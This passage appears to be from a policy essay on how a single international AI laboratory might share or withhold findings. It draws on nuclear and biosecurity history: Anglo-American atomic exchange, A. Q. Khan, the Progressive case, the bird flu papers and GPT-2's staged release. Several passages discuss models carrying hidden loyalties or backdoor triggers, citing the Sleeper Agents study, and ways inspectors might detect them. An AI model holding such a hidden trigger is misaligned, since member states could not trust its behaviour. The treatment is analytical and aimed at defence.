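Britain was the first to hesitate about sharing atomic research. In 1941, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, it became the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb. The British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm when Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had already warned him against leaving the work to the Americans. However much he trusted his neighbour, Cherwell wrote, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for a pilot plant, and was now the side that needed cooperation more.

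*Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) summarises a letter of 14 December 1942 in which James Conant, one of Roosevelt's chief science advisers, argued for cutting Britain off. Conant thought the only reason for allies to share military secrets was to win the war they were fighting. Britain was not producing plutonium or enriched uranium, so learning how would not help it fight. Restricting information to the United States would also make secrecy easier. Conant expected that Canada might retaliate by withholding heavy water and perhaps uranium ore, and he considered the loss of ore more serious. He thought the British would be displeased but not unfairly treated. He also wanted a clear rule quickly, because the line between research and development was "nebulous" and the same people often did both. The next day, Bush (1942), in *Present Status and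 Future Program*, asked the government for clear instructions on exchange with the British.

By February 1943, Churchill was complaining in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)* (1943) that the American War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". On 26 May he telegraphed from Washington that Roosevelt had agreed to resume the exchange of information, on the understanding that the weapon would be ready for use in the war.

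Roosevelt and Churchill approved the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. The United States and Britain agreed not to use the bomb against each other and, without the other's consent, not to use it against anyone else or tell third parties about it. A joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would see all information about the project. Scientists working on the same part of the subject would exchange information fully. The committee would approve separate arrangements for large plants case by case. The American president would decide what commercial use Britain could make of atomic energy after the war.

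The clause on plants let General Groves keep withholding information, as his biographer Robert Norris pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's article. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, visited the plutonium site at Hanford once, and his colleagues saw almost nothing of it. They still learned a good deal about plutonium, because Los Alamos needed their help with the bomb. The members of an AI laboratory could similarly be denied information about how large training systems are run if their treaty promised full exchange of "research" but left the running of those systems to later arrangements.

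### Promises that other officials had not seen

In September 1944, at Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Brown writes that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the agreement. Bush learned that month that the president had discussed post-war relations with Churchill without his American advisers, and wrote in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he was much disturbed. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, and the Secretary of War had to ask Britain for a photocopy.

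A later promise proved just as hard to rely on, although it was easier to find. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation". In *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, traced the dispute that followed. Britain's prime minister, Clement Attlee, thought the phrase covered the design of plants. Truman answered that it covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Attlee argued that Britain was entitled to help because it had given up its own atomic work during the war. He also complained that the Americans cooperated much more willingly on uranium supplies, which benefited them, than on information, which would benefit Britain. American officials also objected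 that the United Nations Charter required them to register any new agreement, so they could not have kept it secret.

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, usually called the McMahon Act, became law that August. It prohibited exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category of "restricted data", which covered atomic weapons, the production of material for them and the use of that material for power. Anyone who disclosed such data to injure the United States could be executed. According to Brown, the bill originally allowed some international exchange, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened opponents of exchange.

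Congress passed the McMahon Act without knowing about the Quebec Agreement, which officials did not disclose to its atomic energy committee until 1947. When Churchill showed Senator McMahon the agreement in 1952, McMahon reportedly said that there would have been no act if Congress had seen it. Even if he was being polite, a promise that one government hides from its own legislature is a poor basis for another government's plans. Member states of an AI laboratory could keep its findings secret, but they would be wise to publish their rights of access to those findings.

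### Did exclusion cause the British bomb?

On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to develop an atomic bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". His better-known remark is that the bomb needed a Union Jack on top of it, but *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history, points out that this comes from an official's recollection on television in 1982.

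The dates suggest that exclusion under the McMahon Act was not the main cause of Britain's own atomic programme. Brown traces Britain's first plans for plutonium production to September 1945, eleven months before the Act. That November, Churchill told Parliament he understood that making atomic bombs was "already agreed", and nobody contradicted him. Minutes of the Combined Policy Committee, the joint body created at Quebec, record that in 1945 the British ambassador announced a research establishment with its own reactor. Britain's plans also made the Americans less willing to share. Arneson says that when Britain announced large plutonium reactors, American officials doubted whether they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack.

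Britain also had reasons for wanting the bomb that American openness would not have removed. *What's the Context?* stresses that ministers felt vulnerable to the Soviet Union and that NATO was still more than two years away. A British Academy account lists governments' stated reasons for having the bomb, including a seat at disarmament talks, influence with the United States and a contribution to deterring attack. It finds hardly any sign of simple national pride, although Bevin had wanted a Union Jack on the bomb.

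American secrecy probably reinforced a decision that British leaders had largely made, and it left Britain to do more of the work alone. It did not delay Britain much. A 1947 record in the State Department's atomic energy files contains an estimate that the missing know-how might delay particular British operations by six months or more without affecting the main course of the work. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952.

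Exclusion might matter more in an AI treaty than it did for Britain, which had not promised to do without a bomb. The members of a sole laboratory would have promised not to build advanced AI, and would keep reconsidering that promise for as long as the treaty lasted. A country with no AI industry could do little if the laboratory withheld its research. But the founders Forethought suggests include Britain, Japan and South Korea, which have engineers and money, and a government that already had doubts might take exclusion as its reason to start a hidden project.

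Britain had some bargaining power with the United States because a 1946 arrangement gave it half of the new uranium ore, and its stocks grew while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 Britain let the Americans have most of the ore in return for exchanges of information in nine areas. The Quebec Agreement also lapsed, ending Britain's right to be consulted before the atomic bomb was used. The Netherlands, which makes the machines used to print advanced chips, could bargain with an AI laboratory in much the same way, but most countries could not.

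The 1948 arrangement was still narrower than Britain wanted, and the exposure of Klaus Fuchs in 1950 ended hopes of anything broader. The two governments reached a durable agreement only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had alarmed Washington by launching the first satellite. American law still forbids exchanging restricted data with other nations, though *Policy of Commission*, the section now in force, allows authorised exceptions. Britain thus got the information after showing that it could manage without it. If an AI laboratory treated its members this way, they would conclude that the surest way to get full access was to build what the treaty prohibited.

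### Khan and the shared centrifuge

Sharing between governments has also led to failure. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty to enrich uranium for power stations together, through a joint company called Urenco. They used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the useful form. In 1972 an Amsterdam contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe. Khan had only a limited security clearance, but he was soon visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo.

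In the autumn of 1974, Khan spent 16 days in a secret part of the plant translating German design documents for the Dutch. India had tested a nuclear device a few months earlier, and Khan had already written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and reported him. In October 1975 Khan's employer moved him to less sensitive work, and in December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts. Ruud Lubbers, a Dutch minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could watch him. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

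West Germany lost one of its best designs through a Dutch contractor that it did not supervise. Khan also took Dutch designs, so sharing less among the partners would have reduced the damage but not prevented it. Better control over who could enter the plant might have done more.

Each extra recipient still adds a risk. Suppose every government holding a secret has a 5 per cent chance of losing it in any year, independently of the others. If two governments hold it, the chance that at least one loses it within five years is about 40 per cent. If nine do, as among Forethought's founders, the chance is about 90 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but a laboratory that treated all its members equally would have to choose carefully what it shared with them.

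Urenco's owners later found a way to let others use centrifuges without learning how to make them. Enrichment plants in New Mexico and southern France run machines based on Urenco's technology on these "black box" terms. An AI laboratory could do much the same by keeping a model on its own computers and letting members use it there. But a country would find it harder to check a sealed model for a hidden loyalty than to measure the uranium that comes out of a sealed centrifuge.

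### When secrecy makes members more willing to share

A leak can destroy trust, as Fuchs's did, so member states may share more with a laboratory that keeps its secrets well. Intelligence services commonly follow a "third party rule", under which a service may not pass on information without permission from the service that supplied it. The Quebec Agreement contained a version of this rule. States might tell the laboratory about a suspected illegal data centre only if they were sure that it would protect their sources.

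The experience of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites in more than a hundred countries, gives some support to this argument. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work, and Scher and colleagues note that leakers face criminal penalties. They connect these protections with the agency's success in getting satellite images and documents from governments. In February 1993, for example, its governing board saw American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the agency demanded a special inspection. But journalists often have the agency's regular reports on Iran within hours, even though these formally go only to member states.

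In June 2025, Iranian media published what they described as captured Israeli documents and claimed that the International Atomic Energy Agency had given Israel confidential information, including the names of nuclear scientists. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June and killed several scientists. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, rejected the accusations of collusion and said that its reports gave no grounds for war. The agency had itself reported in May that Iran had collected and analysed secret agency documents.

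Iran's documents do not establish whether its claim is true, and the agency could not open its files to disprove the claim without breaking its promises to other states. A laboratory with a strict duty of confidentiality could likewise assure one member that it had not favoured another, but it might be unable to show the records.

Such suspicions are sometimes justified. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Governments had lent the inspectors to the United Nations. The body that replaced them employed its own staff, which reduced the problem, but an employee can still work secretly for a government.

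Confidentiality towards the public is easier to justify to members than confidentiality between them. A powerful state that supplies much of the laboratory's intelligence could use the third party rule to stop other members from seeing the evidence against a rival, or against itself.

### Two readers of everything

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would give member states unequal access to information. The technical body that monitors chips and training would give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, and Article X specifies that it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. The two countries would also be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement.

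| Subject | The United States and China | Other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, monitoring and inspection results | Receive everything | Receive what the council chooses to share with selected parties, or "appropriate" information in a dispute |
| Permitted training runs of 10²² FLOP or more | Their inspectors must approve each run in writing | Must show the technical body their code and data |
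| Tests of models | Receive full results | May learn which tests took place and get a summary |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Either can block one | Can request one |

Scher and colleagues' reason for this is that the United States and China have most of the advanced AI, each would suspect the other of cheating, and neither would accept a technical body's assurance that the other was complying. A filter would give both something to dispute. Other countries might accept the inequality if the alternative was a US-China race they could not influence.

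Everyone else would still give up a lot. A South Korean company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to reveal its code and data, and information about the run would go to the governments of its two biggest foreign competitors. The draft promises to protect commercial secrets, but does not explain how this fits with the rule against filtering. South Korea would not get the same information about American or Chinese companies. If it suspected a secret American project, it could ask for an explanation and expect one within five days, but the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory.

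Leaving would be hard too. A departing country would have to give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips, and it could still be sabotaged or attacked if others believed it was building superintelligence. Governments would therefore have most of their bargaining power before they signed. Scher and colleagues expect militarily and economically strong countries to join only if the agreement suits their interests, and they allow for adding council members. Britain, France and Japan would probably insist on seats, which would bring more countries inside but still leave others out.

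The same rule would do more damage in a sole laboratory. MIRI's treaty would stop anyone from building the most advanced AI, so its technical body would mostly handle information about compliance. A laboratory's files would also contain working methods for building stronger systems. Two governments with access to everything could quickly start their own programmes if the treaty failed, and the other members would know it. A fairer rule would give every member the same evidence about violations, incidents and the use of models, and restrict only material that would help someone build stronger systems.

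### Checking without reading everything

Owners of centrifuge plants faced a similar problem after Khan's theft. Inspectors needed to confirm that a plant was not making uranium for weapons, but the owners did not want them to learn how the machines worked. In the early 1980s, six countries with centrifuge programmes agreed with the IAEA and its European counterpart that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year, within two hours of asking. The inspectors could look for changes in the pipework without seeing inside a machine.

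Resident inspectors could do something similar at an AI laboratory. They could count the chips in use, compare them with the declared training runs, and check who had entered the rooms holding the model weights. Scher and colleagues would place inspectors at training sites and forbid them from removing data or storage devices. For inspections of suspected sites, they would let both the inspected country and the country requesting the inspection approve the team. This approval protects against spies, though a country with something to hide could also reject the most capable inspectors.

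Mixed national teams would see more, because they would do the work themselves. If people from four countries assembled the training data, anyone who wanted to add a secret instruction would have to deceive or recruit colleagues from the other three. But staff would also take their knowledge home. *What's the Context?* reports that American officials knew in 1946 that Britain could draw on the scientists returning from Los Alamos, and that they saw Britain as the next most likely country to build a bomb. MAGIC's compartments would reduce this danger, but they would also stop a team from seeing what another team had added to the same model.

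A secure reading room lets representatives examine documents without taking copies. In 2016 members of the German parliament could read draft texts of a planned trade agreement between the European Union and the United States in a guarded room at the economics ministry. They had two hours at a time, could not bring phones or expert advisers, and could not discuss the contents in public. Greenpeace published leaked texts a few months later. Under the same rules, legislators would learn even less from the records of a training run. Representatives examining AI research would need technical staff, computers for running tests, and weeks of access.

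Britain has tried this kind of inspection with software that might have served another state. From 2010, staff with British security clearance examined the code in Huawei's telecommunications equipment at a centre in Banbury, which the Chinese company paid for. They found many security flaws, which British officials blamed on poor engineering and not on the Chinese state. But in 2018 the board overseeing the centre reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because reviewers could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. An AI laboratory could avoid that problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of each model's weights, so that members could check that they were using the model their experts had tested.

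Members could also agree on a test that reveals only its result. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure plutonium inside a sealed container and show only whether it met agreed criteria, so that inspectors would learn nothing about the design of a warhead. The governments never put it into regular use. For AI, members could write tests in secret and run them on a locked computer that held the model and released only the scores. This would keep the tests from the laboratory and the model's weights from the members.

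Tests on a locked computer would still reveal only the loyalties that testers thought to look for. Reviewers who did not know the trigger in *Sleeper Agents* could have read thousands of the model's answers without coming across it. Inspectors, reading rooms and mixed teams would make it harder to plant such a trigger and might reveal evidence of an attempt, but they could not prove that a model contained none.

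Resident inspectors and reading rooms could not show that the laboratory had disclosed everything. An inspector sees only the building where he or she works, and a reading room holds only the documents that somebody put there. The laboratory's own records might be accurate and complete even if the host country had copied the weights and trained a better version at a military site. Members would have to find that site through the treaty's chip inspections, and the host would have to be as open to those inspections as everyone else.

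## How have scientists and governments decided which findings to withhold?

The laboratory can share findings among member states and hide them from everyone else only if somebody can tell which ones to hide. Physicists, judges, biologists and companies have had to make such decisions.

| Case | Who decided | Test | Appeal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission research, 1939–40 | Physicists, later a committee of them | Could it help Germany build a bomb? | Persuasion only | Failed in 1939, worked in 1940 |
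| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Congress, by subject, then one judge | Does it concern nuclear weapons, and would it do grave harm? | Higher courts, which never ruled | Others published the information |
| Bird flu papers, 2011–12 | An advisory board of experts | Do the risks outweigh the benefits? | The same board, with new evidence | Both papers appeared in full |
| University research since 1985 | The agency that pays for it | Does it need classification? | Within the agency | Most of it stayed open |
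| GPT-2, 2019 | The company that built it | Has anyone misused the smaller versions? | None | Full release after nine months |

### Physicists who censored themselves

In 1935, when there was not yet much to hide, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues for secrecy, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Szilard was looking for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. He suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. Szilard had expected his proposal to seem premature, and wrote that many people would see no need to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

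The discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, at the end of 1938 made the danger more real. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls Fermi explaining that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

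In March 1939 two teams at Columbia found that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Fermi believed that scientists ought to publish, but when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, he agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. They then learned that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published the same discovery. Szilard's circle cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but editors would delay printing until they were sure that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Niels Bohr and two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, which was very close to members-only release.

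Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. The team might also lose funding for its work on nuclear power if others published first. An American news report had wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with the same discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, then decided to publish, also in the mistaken belief that the secret was out. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois knew the results, but did not realise that Szilard had told the physicist in confidence.

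Later in April, Joliot's group published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

A second attempt succeeded in 1940, after war had changed people's minds. The American government still left the decision to the scientists, and at a meeting in April an admiral suggested that they censor themselves. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report) records that the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a censorship committee the same month. By the summer, Breit had persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. Its members passed the papers round by post, released the harmless ones and held back the rest, which Breit expected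 to publish later with their original dates.

The committee came too late to stop at least one important paper. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Szilard had just persuaded another physicist to withhold a paper predicting the later steps. He had also held back his own reactor calculations, but he used them to pressure the government, telling it through Albert Einstein that he would publish unless it acted. Scientists at a single AI laboratory could also use the threat of publication to bargain.

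The committee's best-known success began that spring, when Fermi's team measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. It absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, could slow the neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but Pegram sided with Szilard, before Breit's committee was running. German physicists later got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some later historians give secrecy less credit, because a German physicist traced the bad result to impurities and the army thought pure graphite too expensive. Withholding the figure also misled French physicists who had escaped to Britain. They kept working with heavy water, and the British followed them.

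Szilard's campaign depended on there being few laboratories and journals, yet a single refusal defeated it in 1939. A sole laboratory could easily get its own staff to withhold findings, as Breit's colleagues did, but it would have much less influence over a university team that made the same discovery independently and saw no danger in it.

### Information that is secret from birth

After the war, Congress replaced the physicists' judgement with a rule based on subject matter. Under the law that stopped the sharing of atomic research with Britain, information about atomic weapons and their materials is Restricted Data unless officials have released it. People call this information "born secret" because nobody has to classify it. In the government's view, the rule applies even to an idea a private citizen has at home.

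The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) explains how Congress arrived at such a broad rule. The first draft of the law separated basic science, which researchers could share freely, from "related technical information", which officials could restrict. Senators dropped the distinction after months of hearings, during which news broke of Soviet spying. In 1947 the Attorney General thought Congress had probably meant the rule to cover private work, but he saw difficulties in applying it that way and suggested clearer wording. Congress did not change the text. The question hardly arose for thirty years, because nearly everyone who worked with such information did so under a government contract or access agreement.

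In 1979 *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had worked this out from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, stopped the magazine from publishing the technical parts. Judge Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would not work, though he did not think anyone could build a bomb from it, since that would take a large industry and many skilled people. He considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him but decided that it would only produce more conflicting opinions.

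Warren based his decision on what he called a "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would do damage to press freedom that a later judge could repair, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war.

The comparison is reasonable but incomplete. If publication has a probability *p* of causing harm *H* and would otherwise bring a benefit *B*, withholding makes sense when *pH* is greater than *B*. When *H* is a nuclear war, even a tiny *p* is enough to justify withholding, so the decision depends on how small *p* is, and Warren's test doesn't help estimate it. Some advocates of secrecy for AI research think the possible harm is human extinction, and the same reasoning could justify a laboratory in withholding almost any finding.

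After a closed hearing in June, Warren refused the magazine's request to lift the order. He gave some of his reasons in an opinion that the defendants were not allowed to read. The magazine had appealed, but in September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then abandoned its case, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. In November, The Progressive told its readers that it had asked the appeal court to find the secrecy rules unconstitutionally broad and vague. It said this question remained unresolved, and no court has settled it since.

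The lawsuit gave information away. In a public statement to the court, the Secretary of Defense confirmed that the article was correct in general about the bomb's basic principles, although Energy Department rules barred weapons experts from ever confirming or denying such things. Four scientists at a government laboratory complained about this to a senator. Officials classified their letter, then released it the day before a congressional hearing on the case. An AI laboratory that asked a court to stop a paper would likewise reveal that the paper was worth reading.

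### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The American government, which had helped pay for both projects, sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of scientists and security experts. The board could only advise, so the authors and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, would decide what to publish.

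The board unanimously asked the teams to publish their conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Health officials and researchers who needed those details would get them privately. The journals were willing to consider this if the government set up a system for sharing the details, but officials never managed to do so. They would have had to decide who qualified across many countries and find a way round export controls and freedom-of-information law. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full.

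In March the board reconsidered the papers, which had been revised, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Members had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly than early accounts had suggested, because ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. They also gave more weight to the papers' value for monitoring wild viruses for dangerous changes. Both papers appeared within three months.

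The board deserves credit for changing its mind when the evidence changed. But board member Michael Osterholm complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the research, also provided the board's staff. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, so a second country could have blocked the paper whatever the Americans decided. If a laboratory had a dozen member states, many governments could each block a paper unless its treaty dealt with this.

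Redaction failed mainly because nobody had prepared a way to deliver the redacted parts. A single laboratory that planned to rely on members-only release would need a list of authorised readers and a secure way to reach them before its first sensitive finding.

American policy has since moved towards judging research before it starts:

- In March 2012 the government told its agencies to look for dangerous experiments among the projects they funded. Rules for universities followed in 2014, covering 15 germs and toxins and seven kinds of experiment.
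- In October 2014 it stopped funding some work that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such proposals.
- In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, to take effect a year later.
- On 5 May 2025, the day before that date, President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens of projects, including work on tuberculosis, and some scientists said that officials were applying the definition arbitrarily. The deadline passed, and researchers entered 2026 still waiting for the new policy.

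Private funders have moved in the same direction. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, advises them to ask for a publication plan before they award a grant. It also recommends that researchers have a plan to stop work and tell the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. Both ideas would suit an AI laboratory, because a reviewer who is involved before the work is finished can ask for a safer experiment instead of only deciding what to do with the result.

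### Codes and the default of openness

In the 1970s university researchers began to publish work on codes, which until then had been done mostly by the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, and it feared that public research would make both jobs harder. The House Committee on Government Operations recounts that two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which funds university science, in April 1977. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all such work. The foundation had already checked and found that no directive covered research.

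The following year, the NSA had the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on a coding device invented by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor. After press coverage, the agency's director, Bobby Inman, had the case reviewed and found that the material was already in print. He blamed middle managers and began requiring a committee of senior staff to review such orders. When reviewers disagreed about a device for scrambling radio conversations, Inman chose secrecy because he thought the agency should err on the side of national security. The House committee also criticised the agency's habit of telling authors, in effect, that it would rather they didn't publish but could not explain why. It warned that researchers who had been voluntarily submitting their papers might lose patience.

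By then the dispute had spread beyond codes. In February 1980 the Commerce Department used export rules to try to keep foreign scientists out of a computing conference in California. The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, which reported in 1982 that very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union came from universities. The panel wanted no restrictions on university research unless the technology met four conditions:

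- It was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and use.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or other friendly sources guarded it equally well.

President Reagan went further towards openness in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he signed in September 1985. The results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government would have to classify the work. The funding agency would decide this before awarding the money and review the decision from time to time. This largely removed the informal pressure researchers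 had complained about, because an official who wanted secrecy had to use a formal procedure and take responsibility for it.

Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, and it has generally worked well for universities. Codes that academics published now protect online payments. Nobody outside the NSA can say how much intelligence the agency lost because those codes were published. The directive covers only federally funded research and does not override laws such as the rule on Restricted Data. Companies may also keep whatever they like secret.

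The Corson panel's four conditions matter for anyone citing NSDD-189 as a model for AI, because a sole laboratory's capability research would probably meet all of them. The research would move quickly into use, have military value and help a violator soon, and the laboratory would by design be the only lawful source. Much of the laboratory's safety research would fail the third condition, because a method for checking treaty compliance gives a rival little military advantage. The panel's reasoning therefore supports openness for many safety findings and allows secrecy about capability research.

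### What OpenAI did with GPT-2

The AI industry's best-known case of withholding a model began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and asked outside researchers to study how people might misuse the model. In November it released the full version and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

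By then others had shown that keeping the model secret achieved little. In August two recent graduates of Brown University trained and released their own model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of computing. They had no access to OpenAI's training code and worked from what was public. Because OpenAI had announced the result and the general method, others could reproduce what it withheld if they could pay for the computing.

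The staged release gave OpenAI time to observe the smaller versions in use, but this could not reveal dangers that appear only in the largest model or that people take more than a few months to exploit. OpenAI alone decided what to release, though it explained its reasons publicly and outsiders disputed them at length.

Withholding became OpenAI's normal practice. In 2020 it let people use GPT-3 only through its own computers. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and training compute, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason mattered. In August 2025 OpenAI again let people download the weights of new language models, called gpt-oss. Before the release, its staff retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. A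 sole laboratory could do the same, since the test estimates what a hostile user could achieve without waiting for one to appear.

### Could the United States classify AI research?

If the member governments of a sole laboratory wanted to stop outsiders from publishing dangerous findings, each would have to do so under its own law. The United States is the hardest case because the First Amendment to its constitution protects speech so strongly. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether the US government could still classify AI research. Scher also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, and both he and Mark favour restricting dangerous AI, so they had no reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

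Mark and Scher conclude that enforcing such a scheme would probably involve a "classic prior restraint", an order that blocks speech before it is published. American courts presume that these orders are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It failed to show this in 1971, when newspapers printed the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the documents were classified. With nuclear weapons, the government could point to cities that bombs had destroyed, but Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not yet caused comparable destruction. They found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

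Mark and Scher's nearest precedent is the *Progressive* ruling, which other courts need not follow. In the 1990s, courts instead sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who challenged rules that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. They agreed that his source code was protected speech, but that ruling is not binding nationally either. The appeal court distinguished source code, which people read, from the machine instructions that a computer runs. Mark and Scher think that model weights are more like machine instructions, and that the First Amendment therefore probably protects training algorithms but not weights.

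The law would therefore give a sole laboratory the least help with the secrets that are hardest to keep. The laboratory can secure its model weights, and a government could probably forbid their release. But a method that can be stated in one sentence is easy to leak, and an American court would be reluctant to stop anyone from publishing it.

Licensing would be easier to defend than classification. A government could require developers to get approval before releasing a model, if it set clear standards, decided promptly, allowed appeals to the courts and accepted the burden of justifying any refusal. Congress would have to pass a new law for either approach, since no existing law lets an agency classify AI research in general. Writing the detailed rules could then take about eight months under ordinary procedures, counting two government reviews of up to 90 days each and 60 days for public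 comment. If training efficiency triples every year, it would roughly double in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from these delays.

These limits matter less for the laboratory's own staff. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. The laboratory's American researchers could sign similar agreements. But a treaty cannot override the Constitution, so the American government would still have great difficulty silencing a professor who had never worked at the laboratory and had made the same discovery independently.

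### Why the line keeps moving

Every method that relied on defining what to withhold had trouble with the definition. Senators could not separate nuclear science from nuclear technology. In 1980, the NSA offered to take over part of the funding of Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, who was studying what makes some calculations harder than others. His colleague Ronald Rivest feared that if this work counted as cryptography, much of basic computer science would too. A rule covering "all data concerning the training of advanced AI" would be worse, because it would include a lot of ordinary statistics.

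A short list, such as the 15 germs and toxins in the 2014 rules, is easier to apply. But it leaves out whatever its writers did not foresee, and a research laboratory exists to find new methods. The laboratory would probably need a list for routine cases and a person with authority to block publication of a result the list doesn't cover.

A definition of what to withhold also has to deal with facts that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that putting public facts together could create a secret. That is sometimes true, but an author can't check whether it has happened without already knowing the secret. An AI model that can read thousands of papers could also do much of Morland's work of combining public facts for anybody who asked.

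### Judges with something to gain

The people who understood a finding usually had something at stake in the decision. Joliot wanted funding, and the NSA wanted codes it could break. The National Institutes of Health had paid for the bird flu experiments its board was judging. Seven months after the *Progressive* article appeared, the Energy Department told Congress that its secrecy law had been an "effective legal mechanism" in the case. OpenAI could present a commercial decision as a cautious one.

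Warren had no such interest, but he was not a weapons expert and had to choose between conflicting sworn statements from eminent physicists. A judge from outside the field is likely to defer to whichever side describes the worse disaster, which in secrecy cases will nearly always be the government.

### Mistakes that nobody sees

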